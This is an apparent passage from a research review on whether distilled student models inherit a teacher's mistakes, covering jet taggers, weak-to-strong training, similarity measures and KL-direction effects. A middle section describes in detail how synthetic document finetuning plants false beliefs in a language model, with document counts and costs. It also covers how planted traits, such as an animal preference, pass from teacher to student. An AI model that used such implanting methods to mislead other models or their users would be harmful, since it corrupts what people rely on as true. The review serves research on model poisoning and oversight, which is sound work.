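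The published totals for the Shakespeare text are compatible with a wide range of starting points, three of which are shown in the table. Each assumes that the reordered control is the baseline and that agreement rose by 2.2 points where the teacher was right and 10 points where it was wrong. The last two columns give the increase as a share of the disagreement that remained in the control.

| Control's agreement where the teacher is right | Control's agreement where the teacher is wrong | Share of the gap closed, teacher right | Share of the gap closed, teacher wrong |
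|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 11% | 32% |
| 90% | 56% | 22% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% | 44% | 20% |

If the control agreed on 80% of the teacher's correct answers, students favoured the teacher's errors. At 90% they treated right and wrong answers alike, and at 95% they favoured right answers. The 80% figure is the least plausible, because it would mean that when the control and the teacher were both wrong, they chose the same wrong character about 95% of the time, out of 65 possible characters.

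Mason-Williams and colleagues do not answer this objection in their main analysis, which classifies transfer by comparing the two raw increases without correcting for the room each had to rise. Another of their results suggests that the ceiling is not the whole explanation. They trained a smaller Shakespeare student at three temperatures. At temperature 1, agreement rose by at most 6.32 points on the teacher's mistakes and 1.85 on its correct answers, a ratio of about 3.4. The ratio was about 4.5 at temperature 2 and 20 at temperature 4. The teacher and the reordered control stayed the same, so the room to rise hardly changed. A student that closed equal shares of both gaps would therefore have kept the ratio constant. However, the last ratio depends on a gain of only 0.11 points, and students became less accurate as the temperature rose, which by itself reduces agreement on correct answers.

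The objection applies only to the claim of a bias. Where students repeated the teacher's mistakes more often than both controls did, they still inherited some of those mistakes, regardless of how often they matched its correct answers.

### Jets on which two teachers disagree

Particle physics has since supplied a clearer test. When protons collide, they produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists use networks to pick out the jets that came from a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) used a dataset in which the origin of every jet is known. They paired each of six teachers with each of five small student designs and trained the student in each of the 30 pairs three times. They also trained the same five designs without a teacher. The distilled students also learned from the correct labels, with a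 weight of 0.7 on the teacher.

The researchers set every network to accept half of the true top-quark jets, then counted the background jets (those from other particles) that it accepted by mistake. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same design trained without a teacher. The counts for one pair, a small transformer and the strongest teacher, show how much of this overlap existed before distillation. The teacher's published error rate implies that it wrongly accepted about 310 of roughly 200,000 background jets.

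| Background jets wrongly accepted by the student | Among the jets its teacher also accepts | Among the jets its teacher rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a teacher | 211 | 303 |
| Distilled | 235 | 100 |

A student trained without a teacher made about 68% of the teacher's mistakes. Distillation raised this to about 76%, so excess inheritance was only 8 percentage points. Distillation also eliminated 203 mistakes that the teacher did not make, and the student's total fell from 514 mistakes to 335.

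Agreement rose by about 8 points on the jets the teacher got wrong and by only 0.1 points on those it got right, where it had little room to rise. By Mason-Williams and colleagues' definition, this is a strong bias toward errors. Yet the student closed two-thirds of the gap to full agreement on the jets the teacher got right (203 of 303) and only about a quarter on those it got wrong (24 of 99). Distillation was worthwhile for an engineer who wants fewer mistakes.

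Distillation did not help in every case. When Agarwal and colleagues sorted the top-quark jets by the teacher's confidence in the right answer, the teacher had misclassified about half of the jets in the least confident tenth as background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on these jets, and distillation made students more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

The rise from 68% to 76% could also have occurred because distillation made the student a better classifier, and good classifiers may fail on the same hard jets even if none has copied another. To test this, the researchers selected background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected, then compared students of the same design that had learned from one teacher or the other. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher had accepted it.

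This crossed comparison is stronger evidence than raw agreement because only the teacher differs between the two students. The jet is the same, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference. Both students have the same architecture and were distilled, so neither architecture nor the general benefit of soft labels can explain it either.

A difference in the teachers' quality could still look like inheritance if the comparison used only the disputed jets that one teacher accepts. Suppose that students of teacher A accept 50% of disputed jets and students of the better teacher B accept 40%, regardless of which teacher accepted them. On jets that A accepts, A's students would agree with A 10 percentage points more often than B's students would. On jets that B accepts, B's students would agree with B 10 points less often than A's students would. These differences average to zero, whereas copying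 brings students closer to their own teacher in both cases.

The same design could work for language models, and it doesn't need an answer key to detect copying. Researchers would need only inputs on which two teachers differ and students of each. They would need the truth only to tell whether the copied answers were right. (The jet study itself used real inputs and correct labels, so it says nothing directly about students that train on generated text.)

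### Whether larger students copy less

An earlier OpenAI study found that a capable student need not adopt a weak teacher's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels produced by weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The tasks included chess puzzles, predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, and 22 language benchmarks converted to two-way choices.

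They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling here is the strong model's performance after fine-tuning on correct labels. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied its labels. It usually recovered only around 10% when the task was to predict people's preferences.

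The students still copied some mistakes. Their agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors, by copying or by coincidence. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must share its wrong answer on at least 10% of the inputs. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. This resembles the U-shaped curve that Tiapkin and colleagues later found, although in their experiments the harm appeared only after students had trained on the same responses repeatedly.

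Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. This is partly due to the format. When there are only two possible answers, a student that doesn't repeat the supervisor's wrong answer must give the right one. A larger pretrained model knows more, so it would be right more often on these inputs whoever had labelled its training data. To isolate the effect of size on copying, one would take each student's rate of agreement with the supervisor's errors and subtract the error rate, on the same inputs, of a model of the same size fine-tuned on correct labels.

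Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite trend when they varied the width of their Shakespeare students from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At the highest weight on the teacher, the gain in agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4-fold, and the gain on mistakes grew more than fivefold. The two findings are compatible because size can affect both imitation and prior knowledge. The Shakespeare students started untrained, so extra width mostly improved their imitation. Burns and colleagues used pretrained students, so a larger student also had more prior knowledge that could contradict the supervisor, and it saw relatively little data showing the supervisor's quirks. At the other extreme, distillation brought the smallest jet classifier, with about a thousand parameters, no closer to its teacher and gave it no benefit.

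The kind of error also affects whether students repeat it. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes depend on the input, which makes them harder to deal with than randomly flipped labels. In initial experiments with different kinds of error, students outperformed their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate. This fits the distinction between random and structural error, since a student can reproduce a mistake on new inputs only if it has learned some rule for when to make it.

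Burns and colleagues also weakened imitation by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term mainly reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. This is about the clearest sign of convergence on reality that this design can give, though the student's knowledge of reality came largely from pretraining on human text.

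### Mistakes that independent models share

Models that have never exchanged data can make the same mistakes because a question is hard or a wrong answer is tempting. They may also have been trained on the same websites that contain the same misconceptions. An error in the answer key has a similar effect, because every model that answers the question correctly then seems to make the same mistake.

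Accuracy complicates matters further. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match in this sense 82% of the time by chance. For two models with 50% accuracy the figure is 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It has the form

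κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is how often they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA averages it over all questions. For questions with n options, chance agreement is

p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

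where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first part covers agreement on right answers. The second covers agreement on wrong ones, if each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. An older measure, error consistency, had counted two different wrong answers as agreement, which CAPA does not.

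CAPA doesn't remove every kind of coincidence. In the earlier test of 1,000 four-option questions, the teacher and an unrelated learner are each right on 900, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. Suppose the learner finds the same questions hard, so that it errs on 40 of the teacher's 100 mistakes and chooses the teacher's wrong answer on 24 of them. It also errs on 60 questions that the teacher gets right, so the two agree on 840 + 24 = 864 questions. If each chosen answer is given a probability of 1, κ is (0.864 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.27, even though the learner copied nothing from the teacher. This happens because the scale's zero point assumes random errors, and real models don't err at random. CAPA makes pairs of models with different accuracies easier to compare, but measuring how much of their similarity comes from the teacher requires a control student.

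Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. An experiment that takes its baseline from older, weaker models would therefore overestimate how many mistakes today's students inherit from their teachers.

Goel and colleagues also used the weak-to-strong design, with 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Strong students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Burns and colleagues had suggested that a weak supervisor need only draw out what the strong model already knows. Goel and colleagues argue that the supervisor also contributes knowledge, because a weaker model can be right where a stronger one is wrong. If so, a student can get closer to reality both by ignoring its supervisor's mistakes and by learning correct answers from it. But the evidence is a correlation, and training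 also has more to change when the student and supervisor differ more.

### Recognising a teacher by its style

Style can also help trace a student's teacher, and it avoids the problem of shared mistakes because facts rarely dictate how they are phrased. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of several candidate teachers had trained a student, using only the student's output on tasks such as summarisation and question answering. Overlap in exact words and phrases was an unreliable guide. Part-of-speech patterns worked better because students tended to use the same sequences of grammatical categories as their teachers, such as an adjective and a noun followed by a preposition and another noun.

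This has the same logic as the crossed comparison of jet classifiers, because both require a student to resemble its own teacher more than the other candidates. Convergence on reality can't easily explain the match, since many grammatical patterns can convey the same facts. The match is good evidence that form passes from teacher to student, and it could help establish whose output a model was trained on.

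But a similar writing style is not evidence that a student has learned its teacher's beliefs. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same sequence of parts of speech. A student could write like its teacher while correcting the teacher's errors, or keep a false belief after further training had changed its style. To test whether a belief came from the teacher, researchers need a claim that the student would be unlikely to learn from anyone else.

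## Planting a false belief in a teacher

Unrelated models often share a teacher's natural mistakes, so researchers can plant a mistake in the teacher instead. For example, they could train it to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. If its students then recommend 450°F and comparable models do not, the students almost certainly learned that number from the teacher.

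### How researchers implant a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model further on thousands of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined an earlier version of the procedure and tested it on 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta.

The process begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, reasons and consequences, because a false sentence alone leaves too much open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. A language model then lists kinds of documents in which the claim might come up, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and critiques and revises them. This produces 40,000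 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim.

The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and exclude it from the training loss. The model then tends to bring up the claim after the tag rather than everywhere. They also mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the chat model to predict the text of the mixture, as in pretraining, but adjust only a small set of added weights.

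The false claim usually began to show in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. For one of the least plausible, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut the share of open-ended answers that fitted the falsehood from 80% to 50%. The documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with the description. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. More varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but they greatly increased its use of the claim when reasoning about other things.

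### Checking that the teacher holds the belief

A model can repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues tested three further properties, starting with generality. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses.

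To test how robust the planted belief was, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and instructed it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer thinking made almost no difference.

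The third test uses a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. After synthetic document finetuning, the probe mostly classified the planted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 claims they had not planted. For each of the 60 claims, they trained a probe on the other 59 and used it to classify the one left out. The results depended on how plausible the claims had been beforehand.

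| Kind of claim | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The harder probe could not detect any of these as false |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Survived challenges; three of five escaped the harder probe |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenges, but the harder probe detected it |
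| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile under challenge, and the harder probe detected it |

Even when the harder probe detects a planted claim, the teacher may still believe it. The generated documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

An easier way to make a teacher assert something false is to state the claim in its instructions. Models prompted this way also used the claim in related tasks and passed the ordinary truth probe, but they often gave it up when challenged. This behaviour illustrates a difficulty that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. When a model says something false, it can be hard to tell whether it is playing a role or the context has changed what it believes. They argue that fine-tuned models raise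 much the same problem.

Another analysis of activations gives some support to the view that synthetic documents change more than the role a model plays. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, translated activations from a model's middle layers into words as it wrote and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared when a fine-tuned model dealt with a falsehood it had not been trained on, but not when it dealt with one it had been trained on.

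An experiment on students can leave part of this question open. Students usually receive only the teacher's text or probabilities, so the teacher's consistency in expressing the claim matters most. Egregious claims are therefore a poor choice. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If such a teacher wrote a student's training data, the data could contain both the false law and the correct one, and a student that gave the correct law might have copied it from the teacher.

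### Traces that a natural belief would not leave

Narrow training that plants a belief also leaves detectable traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models from before and after such training. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at each of the first five tokens. This difference revealed the training topic even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers magnified the difference, added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about cake baking.

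They then had an AI agent try to work out what 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of them held planted false facts. The agent identified the broad topic for 91% of the models when it had the activation differences and could ask up to five questions. An agent with fifty questions but no activation differences identified it for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

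Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can predict the documents better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the activations with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

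Because of this trace, the whole design could overstate how readily students inherit natural errors. A teacher whose activations always represent cakes may mention them when nobody has asked, so its students would see the false temperature more often than a mistake the teacher had picked up in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims do leak into unrelated answers. For example, a model with a false belief about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brings up the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. The trace can also appear in a student. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from a teacher's lists of numbers, and the agent identified the cats without asking any questions.

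Mixing unrelated text into the training documents weakens the objection. Adding one web page for every ten documents made the traces much fainter, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably name the topic, though in one small model the false belief weakened too. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe uses equal numbers, but their models still mentioned the planted subject somewhat more often than the original model did. This bias mostly makes students more likely to pick up the belief, so their failure to do so would be stronger evidence of resistance than the same failure with a natural mistake.

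### Choosing a falsehood that can serve as a marker

The planted claim must be verifiably false, which rules out opinions and predictions, and models that have had no contact with the teacher should hardly ever make it. The second requirement makes planting harder. Slocum and colleagues found that the higher the probability the original model gave to a false answer, the better the claim tended to take hold (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Claims about events after the end of the training data took hold most deeply, but the original model already favoured many of them. The true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had been surprising, so any model without data on them would give them a low probability. A student that says Assad still rules may therefore lack data on his fall rather than have learned the claim from the teacher.

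As with the jet classifiers, the best comparison uses a second teacher, here one with a contrary belief. The untouched model is a poor substitute because planting a belief has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about a single false fact lose much of their ability to tell real places and things from invented ones. A student of such a teacher might accept odd claims of all kinds. The second teacher should therefore train on the same number and type of documents, with only the claim changed. *Imprinting* (2026) uses similar controls to study dispositions instead of beliefs. Its teachers tend either to accept harmful requests or to avoid them, and their students train only on correct responses to the same science and engineering questions.

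For a numerical claim, the two teachers could err on opposite sides of the truth. If the correct oven temperature is 350°F, one teacher could believe it is 450°F and the other 250°F. The two groups of students should stay about 200 degrees apart if they converge on their teachers, and both should move towards 350°F if they converge on reality. A general tendency to recommend hotter ovens would raise both groups' answers, so it couldn't be mistaken for either result.

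Researchers also have to know how often the claim appears in the student's training data. They can count the mentions and compare the student's error rate with the rate in its data. Or they can remove every mention, so that the student can only inherit the belief through something other than explicit statements. But it can be hard to identify all the text that conveys a belief. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that a teacher's liking for an animal passed to students even through faithful paraphrases of text that expressed dislike of it.

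### Falsehoods that a student could correct and falsehoods that it could not

Even a well-chosen marker may fail to separate the two hypotheses, because a learner can reject a falsehood only if something else it knows counts against it. A little probability makes this precise. Suppose a student's only initial reason to believe a claim is that its teacher makes it, and that the teacher is right about 95% of such claims. The odds on the claim are then 19 to 1. Other evidence changes them according to Bayes' rule:

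New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false)

Under the false inverse cube law, a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 90 Earth years. The inverse square law correctly gives 9.5 to the power of 1.5, or about 29 years. Suppose the teacher states the false law but still writes, from its earlier training, that Saturn takes 29 years to circle the Sun. If the student judges that figure to be 100 times as likely under the inverse square law as under the inverse cube law, the odds on the false law fall from 19:1 to 19:100. The student should then be about 84% confident in the true law, although the teacher never stated it.

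Suppose the researchers plant a false date, so that the teacher believes a village bridge opened in 1874 when it opened in 1871. If nothing else in the data depends on the year, the rest of the evidence is equally likely under either date, and the odds stay at 19 to 1 in favor of 1874. Even a perfect reasoner that cared only about the truth would end up 95% sure of the wrong date.

| Planted falsehood | Prediction if students converge on the teacher | Prediction if students converge on reality |
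|---|---|---|
| Inverse cube law, with the planets' years in the data | Inverse cube | Inverse square |
| Inverse cube law, with the planets' years removed | Inverse cube | Inverse cube |
| Bridge opened in 1874 | 1874 | 1874 |

Only the first row can distinguish the hypotheses. A copied date is good evidence that information passed from the teacher to the student, so it helps identify the teacher, but it is very weak evidence against convergence on reality. The second row is a control. If a student gives the inverse square law even without the planets' years, it has some other source, and a student pretrained on human text almost certainly has one. The table's predictions are for a student with no such source.

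Whether a falsehood is isolated therefore depends on the student. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted trivia questions by how certain a 7-billion-parameter model was of the answer. Another model, trained only on ordinary text, had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain fifth and 5% in the least certain fifth. Most students could probably correct a false date for a famous battle, but few could correct one for a village bridge. Testing the student on each claim before distillation would show whether the falsehood is isolated for that student.

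Slocum and colleagues' results roughly follow this division, since the claims that nothing contradicted took hold most deeply and those that contradicted basic science were fragile. But most of the subtle falsehoods survived even though they also conflicted with things the model knew, so a model may not correct a false belief even when it has the evidence to do so.

### How close the experiments come to a direct test

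No published experiment appears to have planted a false fact about the world in a teacher, trained students on the teacher's ordinary output, and measured how many of them adopted it. Synthetic document finetuning is a partial version of this experiment. One model writes the documents and another learns from them, so the writer is in effect a teacher, though it follows instructions and need not believe what it writes. The results show that a model can take on false beliefs from another model's text when thousands of documents assert them. They don't show what happens when a teacher that holds the belief writes about many subjects and the claim comes up only occasionally.

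They also suggest that falsehoods spread better when they support each other, because documents that agreed with the description produced stronger belief. But Slocum and colleagues diluted their documents with general web text, not with true statements about the same subject. A corpus that mixed true statements with random falsehoods in one version, and with mutually consistent falsehoods in another, would test whether students learn the most coherent account or the most frequent one.

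An experiment with artificial facts comes closer to the missing test. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026), a fact is a random table that assigns a digit to every pair of digits. No rule connects the entries, so a model can know an entry only from training. All the models began with 20 such tables. Tang and Yang taught a teacher five more, then trained students by on-policy distillation with reverse KL on problems that required the new tables. Averaged over four models, the students correctly answered 13.12% of simple questions about the new tables, compared with 0.03% for students of an unchanged teacher.

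Students picked up skills far more readily. When the teacher had instead learned to combine known tables in a branching order, its students solved 79.10% of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.72% for the control.

The title overstates the contrast somewhat. Each simple question has a four-digit answer, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If the digits are about equally hard and errors are independent, a score of 13% is compatible with getting up to 60% of the digits right, since 0.6⁴ is about 0.13. The students may have learned a good part of the tables, though not enough to use them reliably.

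Replacing reverse KL with forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. The mathematics suggests why. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and one wrong answer 0.99, while the teacher has these the other way round. A step of training changes the raw score of the right answer in proportion to the slope of the divergence:

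Forward KL: 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

Reverse KL: 0.01 × [ln(0.99/0.01) + 4.50] ≈ 0.09

Here 4.50 is the reverse divergence. Reverse KL multiplies the push towards the right answer by the student's own low probability for that answer. This makes the push about eleven times weaker, so a student that is confidently wrong barely responds.

The students that failed to learn the new random tables weren't correcting their teacher, because nothing contradicts a random table. Likewise, a student that comes out of on-policy distillation without its teacher's false belief may simply have learned no new facts. Researchers could check this by planting an unfamiliar true fact in the same teacher. If students learned the true fact but not the false one, that would favour convergence on reality. If they learned neither, the result would not be evidence for or against it.

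### Wrong answers that still teach

Students can also gain from a teacher's text when every conclusion in it is false. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, for each of 3,000 mathematics questions. The right answer came at the end of 22,222 traces, and a wrong one at the end of 25,778. They trained students on one set or the other, then tested them on their training questions.

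The table gives the accuracy of the student Qwen3-4B-Base under two training losses. The standard loss rewards the logarithm of each token's probability, and the alternative rewards the probability itself.

| Loss | Before training | After right-answer traces | After wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.1% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Probability | 13.1% | 35.4% | 34.1% |

A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have dropped towards zero. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at 6.9%, also improved, and the kind of trace again made little difference. On mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers, averaged across models and losses.

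Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation mainly teaches students to organise what they already know into long, structured reasoning. In another experiment that supports this, they trained students only on questions the students could already answer at least seven times out of eight. These students still improved on other problems about as much as students trained on a random selection of questions.

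So the students learned the form of the teacher's reasoning without adopting all of its conclusions, and that form made them right more often. This resembles convergence on both the teacher and reality. But most of the steps in the wrong traces were correct. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the teacher had to multiply a long row of fractions in which almost everything cancels. It recognized the pattern, wrote out the terms and cancelled them correctly, but it started at the second fraction instead of the first and so got 503/2 instead of 502. A student trained on that trace sees one false step among many correct ones, and the false step conflicts with all the other arithmetic the student knows. A student can therefore correct mathematical slips, but the result shouldn't be generalized to isolated facts such as dates, which have no working that could expose an error.

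Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a student repeats its teacher's specific errors, which is the most important measurement for copying. Under the standard loss, the student trained on wrong answers still got about 65% of the questions wrong. It may have repeated the wrong answers in its training traces or made different mistakes. Its excess inheritance, with the student trained on right answers as the control, would measure how many of the teacher's false conclusions it learned along with the form.

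## Planting an error at a known rate and watching it spread

Errors in an answer's format are much easier to count than false beliefs, which a student can repeat in many different wordings. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher make a single-token formatting error at a chosen rate and tracked the error through on-policy distillation. Whether it spread depended on the direction of the KL divergence, as it did for Tang and Yang's random tables.

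### A list that ends one item early

Each model received eight items with IDs and returned a list with a score for each. In some runs the items were products that might match a shopping query, and in others reviews of fashion products. A valid answer contains each of the eight IDs exactly once, so a program can check whether an answer is valid.

To plant the error, the researchers fine-tuned each teacher on correct lists, a random fifth of which they had cut off after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list one item early in 19–22% of their answers to new prompts. The students had learned the task from uncut lists and ended early at most once in 808 answers. Each student had a larger teacher from its own model family. The four families were Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (Alibaba), Llama 3 (Meta) and Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI).

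The researchers compared two training objectives, using the same starting student, teacher and prompts for both. Under reverse KL, each token the student wrote received a credit equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. Under forward KL, the teacher sampled a token at every position in the student's text, and the student trained towards that token. Training lasted 42 steps of 128 prompts each. The researchers then sampled four answers to each of about 200 held-out prompts and subtracted the student's starting error rate from its new one.

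| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise under reverse KL (points) | Rise under forward KL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

Forward KL raised the student's rate of early closing more when the teacher's error rate was higher, which suggests that it doesn't simply disrupt the format regardless of the teacher. With Qwen3 teachers that closed early in 2.25%, 8.0%, 48.3% and 77.9% of their answers, the student's rate rose by 1.2, 4.1, 25.2 and 62.8 points from its own earlier level. The student's rate did not always change smoothly during training. At step 28, students of the last two teachers were both closing early in 76% of their answers. Reverse KL stayed at or near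 zero with all four teachers.

Two other errors gave the same result. When teachers repeated the fourth item's ID in fifth place, forward KL raised the rate of this error by 14 to 20 points and reverse KL raised it by under 0.05. Another teacher sometimes wrote database queries that returned two rows instead of one. Students trained on it with forward KL came to make this mistake about as often as the teacher did, while those trained with reverse KL never made it.

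### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Write p for the student's probability of closing the list early and q for the teacher's. The log-odds of the error are ln(p/(1 − p)). Under reverse KL, the credit for closing is ln(q/p) and the credit for continuing is ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). On average, a step of training changes a token's raw score by the student's own probability of that token, multiplied by the amount by which its credit exceeds the average credit. For the error, this is

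p · (1 − p) · [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

The raw score for continuing falls by the same amount, which doubles the effect on the log-odds. Each time the student reaches the decision, the log-odds therefore change by

Reverse KL: 2η · p(1 − p) · [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

Forward KL: 2η · (q − p)

where η is the learning rate. Both expressions are zero when p equals q, so both objectives lead to the teacher's error rate in the end. The usual account of reverse KL, that the student settles on one of the teacher's likely outputs, therefore doesn't explain the result. The two objectives differ in speed, for the same reason as with the random tables: reverse KL scales the push by the student's own small probability, here through the factor p(1 − p).

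Li and colleagues work this out for q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007. The teacher's log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 and the student's are ln(0.0007/0.9993) = −7.264, a difference of 5.877. With η set to 1, the changes are:

Reverse KL: 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × 5.877 ≈ 0.0082

Forward KL: 2 × (0.2 − 0.0007) ≈ 0.399

Forward KL pushes almost 50 times as hard. Its advantage shrinks quickly as the student begins to make the error:

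| Student's error rate | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.399 | 49 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.380 | 5.9 |
| 3% | 0.122 | 0.340 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.200 | 1.4 |

The rate of 0.0007 is one early close in 1,424 answers. Li and colleagues later drew 300,600 answers from the Qwen3 student that had not been trained on the error, and found a rate of about 0.00011. With that rate, the same formulas give a ratio of about 235.

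### Changing the push at one decision

To test this explanation, the researchers changed only the size of the push at the decision after the seventh item. They used a version of reverse KL that compares teacher and student on every token in the vocabulary, so training could act on the error even if the student never wrote it. Even so, after 42 steps only 2 of 4,000 answers from the Qwen3 students closed early. On the starting student's text, the decision accounted for 0.6% of positions but only about 0.1% of the total push, compared with 5–14% under forward KL.

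The researchers then enlarged the push at this decision to the size it would have under forward KL, without changing its direction. After this change, 818 of 4,000 answers closed early, close to the teacher's rate. The same change raised the count for Llama from 0 to 584 out of 2,424. On Qwen3, tripling the push was enough to bring the error rate to 7.2%.

They also ran the opposite experiment, shrinking forward KL's push at the decision to the size it would have under reverse KL. This removed the error on Llama but only about halved it on Qwen3, where training on other tokens evidently moved the decision too. Taking larger steps throughout training did not have the same effect as changing the push at the decision. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed Qwen3's weights slightly more per step than forward KL did, but it raised the error by at most 0.9 points, compared with 22.9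 for forward KL.

The reverse-KL students' apparent resistance to the error came from the size of the training signal. A stronger signal at one token made them adopt the error, while their prior knowledge and the evidence in the prompts stayed the same. Without this intervention, they would have looked like good examples of convergence on reality, because their prior knowledge favored the correct eight items and they kept to eight although the teacher often did not. They were still learning from the teacher elsewhere, since their divergence from it over all the other tokens fell by almost 9%.

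### Errors that arrive late or through another decision

Reverse KL can also transmit the error if training lasts longer. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it and ended at 17–20%, about the teacher's rate. The other five closed early at most once in 800 answers at every check. All five students trained with the version that scores the whole vocabulary had acquired the error by step 84. Model families differed on the same task. Two of eight Olmo 3 students acquired the error and kept it, but only one of 24 Llama students did.

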